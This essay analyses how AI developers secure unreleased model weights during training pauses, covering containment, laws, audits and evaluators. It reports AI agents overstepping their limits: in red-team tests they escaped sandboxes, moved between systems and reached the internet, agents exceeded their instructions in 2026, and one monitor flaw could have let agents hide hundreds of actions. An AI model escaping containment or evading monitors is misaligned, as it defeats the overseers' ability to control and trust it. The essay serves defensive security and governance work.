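| Stop people stealing weights | Stronger weight protection and encryption | Highly restricted clusters; in-house replacements for some outside software |
| Contain AI agents | Stronger *sandboxes* (sealed-off environments for running code); monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | Pause on riskier training environments; limits on internal use of one model |
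| Both | No internet access for frontier training; fewer permanent permissions; better security logs | Repairs to 18,000 internal issues |

A network rule that keeps an agent off the internet can also stop a thief from sending weights out. OpenAI designed its new network controls so that breaking into one task or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks, and a human intruder would face the same obstacle.

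OpenAI's monitoring of agents would do much less against human thieves, because a dishonest employee who copies a file by hand produces no model reasoning to inspect. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. Staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

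Anthropic's November measures were more clearly aimed at preventing theft. The restricted clusters are meant to make weights harder to steal, and Anthropic plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its training methods. It has had containment problems too. The filing disclosed that four models had reached live outside systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because a testing environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. According to NDTV, Anthropic then suspended some hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

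Containment matters less during a full halt because the developer is running few or no agents. The developer could switch off most of its agent monitoring and spend the money on guarding stored weights. If researchers kept using the withheld model as an agent, the developer would need both kinds of defence.

### Making the restart conditional on better security

Improving security normally slows a developer down, so teams with deadlines have a reason to ask for exceptions. If training cannot restart until security improves, helping with that work becomes the way for those teams to get back to their own.

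OpenAI applied this approach to individual pieces of work. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. Teams had to move their experiments to environments that met the new standard before restarting them. By 18 August, many tasks involving Astra were still waiting to move, and safety research had priority.

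The condition motivates a developer because waiting can put it behind its competitors. WPXI reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer in a full halt with no prospect of restarting would have much less to gain from finishing the work. It could recreate some of the incentive by attaching the condition to something its staff still want, such as research access to the withheld model. For example, if the team that guards the weights failed an intrusion exercise, experiments would stop until the team had repaired the weakness.

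How strict a restart condition is depends on the people who judge whether it has been met. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. Meeting those requirements did not keep every model off the internet. In September, a research model got online through a configuration error, even though the August work had been meant to prevent unauthorised internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, so some of its defences may have worked as intended.

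Before the next restart, OpenAI tested its repairs more directly by having teams of AI agents try to break out. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company also barred internet access for frontier training.

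Anthropic's condition is less specific. Amodei will extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, but "satisfied" is vague. A stricter condition would name a test in advance, such as whether hired specialists can copy a dummy file the size of the model from the new cluster within a month.

The incentive also disappears when training restarts. If borrowed engineers then return to their old teams, nobody may have time to maintain what they built. A developer could avoid this by making its permission to train expire every few months unless it passes the same test again.

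### Effort and measured protection

Nearly everything known about these measures comes from the companies that took them. The staff transfers, new clusters and repaired flaws probably made theft harder, but it is unclear by how much, because neither company has published how often a simulated thief could reach its weights before and after a pause.

OpenAI's escape tests revealed weaknesses that ordinary operation had not, including a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. OpenAI also said its agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit without its monitors noticing. Harder routes may still exist, and the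 tests did not cover theft by people.

Outside checks have been limited. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

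Running the same intrusion exercise before and after the repairs would give a better measurement. If five of ten hired teams reached a dummy copy of the weights before a pause and only two of ten did so afterwards, that would be weak evidence of improvement, because a drop at least that large would appear by chance about one time in six if the defences had not changed. AI agents could reduce this uncertainty by making hundreds of attempts at modest cost. However, repeated attempts by one model tend to find the same holes, so a developer would still need some human teams.

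### The capability trap

In their 2001 article *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, MIT researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman describe why improvements in organisations often fail to last. They argue that a team's output depends on the hours it works and on its *capability*, meaning how much it achieves in each hour. Capability grows when people spend time on training, maintenance and better methods, and declines when they do not.

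A team under pressure can raise its output by working harder or by improving its capability, but the two compete for limited time. Cutting improvement work raises output immediately, while the loss of capability appears later. Managers may not connect that loss to the earlier cut, and when output falls they demand more effort, which leaves even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the *capability trap*.

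Suppose a security analyst spends 30 hours a week on alerts and 10 hours improving the rules that produce them. She handles 10 alerts an hour, or 300 a week, and her work on the rules is just enough to keep that rate steady. Her manager asks her to spend all 40 hours on alerts, and she immediately handles 400 a week. But the neglected rules produce more confusing alerts, so her hourly rate falls by 5% a month. After six months, she handles 294 a week, fewer than at the start, although she spends 10 more hours on them.

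An organisation has to accept lower output for a while to escape the trap. A pause makes this easier, because nobody is waiting for a new model and experienced engineers can spend months on repairs. The danger returns when managers cut the budget or move the engineers back to product work. Managers may be more likely to do so when defences are strong, because a company with few security problems has little visible reason to keep paying for maintenance.

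### Protection over 24 months

Protection after a burst of effort depends on how quickly it wears away and how much the developer keeps investing. Let P be a score for the overall state of its defences, starting at 50. Each month, investment adds points and neglect removes 5% of the score:

P next month = P this month + investment − 0.05 × P this month

All the numbers are invented, and a score of 50 does not mean a 50% chance of stopping a thief. The score starts at 50 and loses 5% a month, so an investment of 2.5 points a month would at first exactly replace the loss.

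Suppose the developer invests 6 points a month for the first six months. P rises from 50 to 53.5 in the first month and reaches about 68 by month 6. The table shows what happens if monthly investment then drops to 1.5 points, as it might if money runs short during a full halt, or returns to 2.5.

| Month | P if investment drops to 1.5 | P if investment drops to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
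| 6 | 68 | 68 |
| 12 | 58 | 64 |
| 18 | 51 | 60 |
| 19 | Just below 50 | 59 |
| 24 | 45 | 57 |

With the deeper cut, protection stays above its starting level for about a year. During that time managers would see savings, and defences that still looked better than before the pause, so they might reasonably conclude that the cut was harmless. Repenning and Sterman warn about this delay between a cut and its visible harm.

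The burst followed by the deeper cut takes 63 points of investment over two years, compared with 60 for a steady 2.5 a month. The steady developer ends with better protection, at 50 instead of 45. The developer that invested heavily at first has better protection on average, at about 56, so it might face a lower total risk of theft over those two years. But if the pause continued and its investment stayed at 1.5, its P would drift down towards 30.

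Stronger defences also cost more to maintain. Holding P at 68 takes about 3.4 points a month, compared with the 2.5 that was enough before the pause. A developer that improves its security and then returns to its old budget will slowly lose some of the gain.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

The table below changes one assumption at a time, starting from the case in which the developer invests 6 for six months and 1.5 afterwards.

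| Change | P at month 24 |
|---|---|
| No change | 45 |
| Later investment is 1.9 instead of 1.5 | 50 |
| Protection wears away at 2.5% a month instead of 5% | 71 |
| Protection wears away at 10% a month | 21 |
| The burst lasts 12 months instead of six | 58 |
| The burst lasts six weeks | 38 |

How quickly defences weaken matters most, and nobody has measured this at an AI developer. Y-12's broken camera and cancelled patrols suggest that some protection can disappear within months, but the root-key ceremonies show that a well-designed routine can last for many years. The rate at an AI developer would depend on which defences it had built and how many of its staff left.

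The six-week row uses the minimum length of Anthropic's delay, but it is not a forecast for Anthropic, which still has income and may keep its transferred staff on security after training restarts. The row illustrates how little to expect from a short burst of investment if investment then falls well below what upkeep requires.

A developer could also use the burst to reduce the rate of wear. Deleting a copy of the weights requires no upkeep, and a hardware limit on outgoing data needs less attention than a rule that staff must enforce every day. Suppose half of the initial effort, 3 points a month, goes into such work and cuts the rate from 5% to 3% from month 7. P would then reach only 53 at month 6, but with a later investment of 1.5 points a month it would still be about 52 at month 24 and would settle at 50. A developer that expects its budget to shrink should therefore prefer measures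 that need little upkeep, even if others would protect more at first.

Smaller bursts at regular intervals could have a similar effect. With 1.5 points in an ordinary month and 6 in every fourth or fifth month, P would eventually settle close to 50. Anthropic's new waiting period could provide occasions for these bursts. For 14 days after training each model that advances its capabilities, the company will not use that model to help build more powerful ones, but it can use the model for security work once the model is cleared for internal use. Engineers could spend that time on overdue maintenance. A fully paused developer would have no new models to trigger the waiting period, so it would need to schedule the maintenance by date.

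The calculation so far leaves out relative decay. Suppose attackers improve, and the score needed for the same level of safety rises by half a point a month, from 50 to 62 over two years. Even with a later investment of 2.5 points a month, P would fall below the required score from month 20. To reach 62 at month 24, the developer would need to invest about 2.9 points a month.

A single score also hides gaps such as the one in RAND's example, a less secure copy of the weights kept elsewhere.

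### Maintenance by AI systems

OpenAI expects that its models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. If AI made maintenance cheap, budget cuts would do less damage. In the main example, the developer needs 1.9 points a month after the burst to end where it started, but pays for only 1.5. AI tools that provided about a quarter more protection per dollar would close that gap.

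AI could also slow the erosion of defences. Software can check every night whether a server still records access, whether former employees still have accounts, and whether two supposedly independent defences rely on the same password. People tend to stop doing such checks after a year of finding nothing. Automated checks can fail without anyone noticing too, so someone has to test them by introducing faults on purpose.

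Recent evidence partly supports this hope. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws during a pause of only 11 days, and Claude is helping Anthropic write replacements for outside software. But finding weaknesses for a few weeks under close supervision is easier than maintaining defences for two years with a small staff.

AI maintenance would also add risks. An agent that repairs servers and reviews permissions needs extensive access, so a thief who deceived it might get past several defences at once. The agent might also exceed its instructions, as agents at both companies did in 2026. The weakness that METR and Redwood found could have let agents hide their actions.

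A developer can limit that risk by restricting what the agent may do alone. It could let the agent search for faults and prepare repairs but not read the weights, approve access or change its own monitoring. Two people would have to approve any repair to the systems around the weights. They would need enough time and knowledge to reject a bad repair, so the developer would still have to pay for some experienced staff however capable its AI became.

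## Laws, audits and outside checks on a paused developer

An outsider might notice that a developer's defences have weakened when its own staff no longer do, but as of December 2026, few rules require developers to allow outside checks. Laws in three US states and the European Union touch on the security of model weights, but Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, and those start in 2028. The state laws also place their main duties on companies with high revenue, so a developer that stopped selling could escape those duties while it still held the weights.

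### State laws and the revenue threshold

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, addresses withheld weights most directly. It requires large developers to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders, and risks from internal use. The law applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model, so stopping training does not end these duties.

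However, the developer decides how much security to promise. It must review the framework at least once a year, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes, but nobody has to audit it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that a developer may redact details for cybersecurity reasons, so the public may not see the part about securing model weights. The law also requires a report on each new model, but only when the developer releases it.

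The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.5% of the $200 million a year that the paused owner in the earlier example spends on security. A developer must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a thief quietly copied a withheld model, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone, and the weak incentive that Brundage described would remain.

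New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes an earlier version of the act that required reasonable cybersecurity and barred developers from releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. A ban on release would have no effect on a model its developer is already withholding. The final law follows California's approach more closely and requires no independent audit.

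Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that auditors need expertise in frontier models and must have no financial conflicts, and that the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report. The framework they audit must cover the security of model weights, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

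Employees may notice a problem well before the annual audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous reporting channel that large developers must run, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries to directors. An analyst who now works nights alone could use the channel to report that the shift is understaffed.

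All of this depends on the developer being "large". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the threshold as more than $500 million of revenue in the preceding calendar year, and California uses the same figure. Suppose a developer begins a full halt on 1 July 2027. Its sales in the first half of that year keep it above the threshold for 2028, so it has to pay for an Illinois audit. If it sells almost nothing in 2028, it stops being large on 1 January 2029, 18 months into the halt. It then no longer needs a framework or an audit, although losing its weights would be as dangerous as before. A developer owned by a bigger company, such as Google, would stay covered in California because the law there also counts affiliates' revenue.

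In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a broader test, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The proposed federal rules would apply to developers of powerful models that have either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research. This would cover a developer that stopped selling but kept a large research programme. In a full halt, research spending might also fall below the threshold.

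Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating large developers as companies rather than regulating particular models or uses. This approach suits withheld weights because it applies whether or not a model is released. However, a company that shrinks could stop meeting the definition of "large" and escape its duties. A simple solution would be to keep the duties in force for as long as the company holds the weights.

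### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a safety and security chapter. Developers that sign it agree to protect a model until they securely delete its weights or make them available for anyone to download. This commitment still applies if their revenue falls. They must also state which kinds of attacker their defences should stop, which gives outsiders a claim to test.

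The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. The Act's duties for such models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a full halt left a company with no sales, the fixed amount would matter more than the percentage. The Act covers models that companies place on the EU market. It probably still applies to a model that a developer has sold there and then withdrawn, but it may not cover one that never went on sale.

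The security commitment also exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes a related exemption in the state laws, whose definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from information already public in similar form. Both exemptions make sense, since a thief gains little from stealing what is free elsewhere. But a withheld model can be less capable overall than a downloadable one and still be better at one dangerous task, so the developer should compare the two on that task before it relaxes its defences.

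### Company policies and the White House accord

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, relies mainly on regular risk reports and the goals in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports cover unreleased models such as Model 2, so the policy applies to models that are not for sale. In the roadmap, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now. That would forbid weakening them, but not letting them fall behind as attackers improve.

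Anthropic can change the policy, as it has before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model at the third level without having published everything it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and it had set capability thresholds for the fourth level. The policy's version history did not highlight the change, although a linked comparison of the two texts did. A paused developer short of money could weaken a security promise in the same way, and few outsiders might notice.

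OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger security for models the company rates "High" and safeguards during development for those it rates "Critical". It therefore covers a Critical model that OpenAI holds without releasing, but OpenAI's own staff and leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds outside review. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models "during training and deployment", have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent evaluator and put a board committee in charge, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The listed controls concern how models behave, such as whether they hack other systems, and the monitoring commitment would not cover a model in storage, which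 is in neither training nor deployment.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it creates no new legal requirement. Trump also described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

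| Rule | Covers a model that is not for sale? | Who checks, and how often | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, while the developer counts as large | No required auditor | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably, with similar limits | No required auditor | Action by the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, while the developer counts as large | Independent auditor, yearly | Action by the attorney general |
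| EU code and AI Act | Yes if the developer has sold it in the EU; otherwise doubtful | European Commission, no fixed schedule | Fine under the AI Act |
| Anthropic's policy | Yes | Anthropic, with some outside reviewers | Criticism; Anthropic can revise the policy |
| OpenAI's framework | Yes at the highest risk ratings | OpenAI | Criticism; OpenAI can revise the framework |
| White House accord | Unclear for a model in storage | Evaluator chosen by the company, no fixed schedule | No legal penalty |

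Private lawsuits add little to enforcement of the state laws. Illinois and New York expressly bar individuals from suing under them, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

### Embedded evaluators

Controls can weaken in the months between annual visits. *Embedded evaluators* are outside specialists who work inside a developer for a longer period, with access similar to an employee's. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. He wanted them to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. Their checks could include who can read withheld weights.

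According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish.

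OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged:

- **Duration.** The agreements are short pilots. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks.
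- **Access.** Evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to.
- **Subject.** All four study how models behave or how well OpenAI's tests and monitors work. None checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.
- **Publication.** Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

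OpenAI calls this a first phase, so access could widen. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has not kept the full promise either, because both companies want to protect their intellectual property.

That reluctance has a security justification too. If six evaluators who could read the weights joined five employees who already could, the chance of at least one leak would rise from about 10% to about 20%, using Nevo's figure of 98% confidence in each person. But evaluators can use account lists, access logs, staffing records and the results of intrusion exercises to check how well a company guards its weights, without being able to read the weights themselves.

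Outside reviewers also need time. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a whole frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. A full halt would make the job easier, because the company would produce less to read, but the arrangement might end if nobody paid for the reviewers' work.

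### What an audit can find, and how it can fail

Suppose 400 servers can reach a withheld model, and the developer states in its framework that all of them send their logs to the security team. Each month, three more servers stop sending logs after an update. The dashboard still shows 100% coverage because it counts only the servers that report. After a year, 36 servers (9%) send no logs, and nobody on the team has noticed because the dashboard looks the same every month.

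In month 12, an auditor takes a list of servers from the purchasing and network records, compares it with the list of machines that sent logs that week, and finds all 36 servers that sent none. The check works because the auditor's list does not come from the security team. If the auditor did this every three months, each check would find about nine such servers, and the average number not sending logs would fall from 18 to between four and five.

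The same audit could fail in several ways. The auditor might correctly confirm that a logging policy exists and that a manager has signed 12 monthly reviews, but never test the servers. Or the auditor might test a random sample from the dashboard's own list, which omits silent servers, so even a sample of hundreds would include none. A review by METR (2025) of an Anthropic risk report drew on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. Such evidence can expose a weak argument, but staff cannot tell a reviewer about servers they have forgotten.

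A vague framework can also let a developer pass an audit. If the developer had promised only "appropriate monitoring", an Illinois auditor might have to accept 91% coverage as compliance. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify a risk report that is hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. An auditor who checked only the SB 53 framework could miss a broken promise in the policy, though having two documents is not evidence of bad faith.

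Auditors can also grow too close to the company. Suppose the same firm returns in month 24 and finds 30 silent servers, down from 36 a year earlier. Because the number has fallen, and because the auditor knows and likes the manager who promises to fix the rest, the auditor reports the problem as minor and, like the staff, comes to accept it as normal.

Financial ties between a developer and its evaluators make this more likely. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, one of its evaluators, directly, and that they already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence,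 including holding no shares in the company, among the things evaluators need.

A regulator could choose the auditor, or the developer could pay one from a reserve set aside before the pause. Changing audit firms every few years would also help, though each new firm has to learn the systems, and more outsiders would know the weaknesses. The auditor should also test whether staff notice faults. It could, with one executive's permission, switch off logging on five unimportant servers and measure how long the security team takes to notice.

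### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes five principles for a US law. The table draws on the accounts in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The last two columns are inferences.

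| Proposal | Bearing on weight security | Effect in a full halt |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training or internal use | Could include the risk of theft | None unless staff still use the model |
| Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model | Small unless the tests cover theft | Small, because there is no release to block |
| Embedded evaluators | Could check access and staffing all year | Large if access and funding continue |
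| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps to build better ones | None directly | None, because no new models appear |
| Power to block training or use when safeguards lag behind capabilities | Could make a restart depend on better security | Small if the company has no plan to restart |

InfoCom reports that he also wants the US to protect model weights and confidential training methods, as one of a set of measures to stay ahead of China. This is the most direct proposal on theft, but its effect would depend on who had to provide the protection and who checked it.

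Amodei's principles suit an active developer better than a paused one, as one would expect from someone who opposes a general pause. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A permanent ban would make custody of model weights more important, because companies might already hold models that they could never sell. The ban would need a rule on whether to guard or destroy those weights.

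Amodei would also leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new law. Liability does not depend on a release, so a paused developer would still have a reason to protect its weights. That incentive would be weaker late in a full halt, when the company might have little money left to pay damages.

### Deleting the weights

A developer no longer has to guard a model once it has destroyed every copy. It can make an encrypted copy useless by erasing the key, but for other copies it has to overwrite or physically destroy the drives. Finding every copy is harder, because there may be backups, old checkpoints, variants that researchers made and copies at cloud providers. An auditor can watch someone shred a drive but cannot prove that no other copy exists, so the developer should keep a full list of copies from the day it finishes training.

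In the earlier example, an owner with $2.5 billion to lose from a theft spends $200 million a year on security and still faces a 10% chance of theft each year. Deleting the weights would save it about $450 million a year in security spending and expected losses, or $900 million over two years. If training the model again would cost $1 billion, deletion is cheaper unless the owner is at least 90% likely to want the model back. If the company has other models to guard, deleting one saves almost none of the security spending, and the break-even point falls to 50%. Neither percentage accounts for the harm to other people, which came to $40 billion per theft and strengthens the case for deletion.

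If the developer deleted the model's weights, it would lose more than the cost of retraining. It could no longer use the model to look for flaws in its own software or study it to learn whether models like it are safe, which may be what the pause was for. Courts or regulators might need the weights as evidence. Deletion would not help if a thief already had a copy, and it would leave the developer unable to test what the stolen model can do. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, and of those it uses heavily internally, for as long as the company exists. That promise covers most of its important models, so deleting any of those would break it.

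A developer that deleted the weights would still have to guard its training methods and data. A thief could use them to build a similar model, but would need the computing power to train it as well as to run it.

A company that is not ready to delete its model could encrypt the last copy and divide the key among five people at separate organisations, any three of whom could restore it. No single employee could then leak a usable model, and guarding the file would cost much less. The company could also set a date for the holders to destroy their parts of the key unless an outside reviewer had approved a new reason to keep the model.
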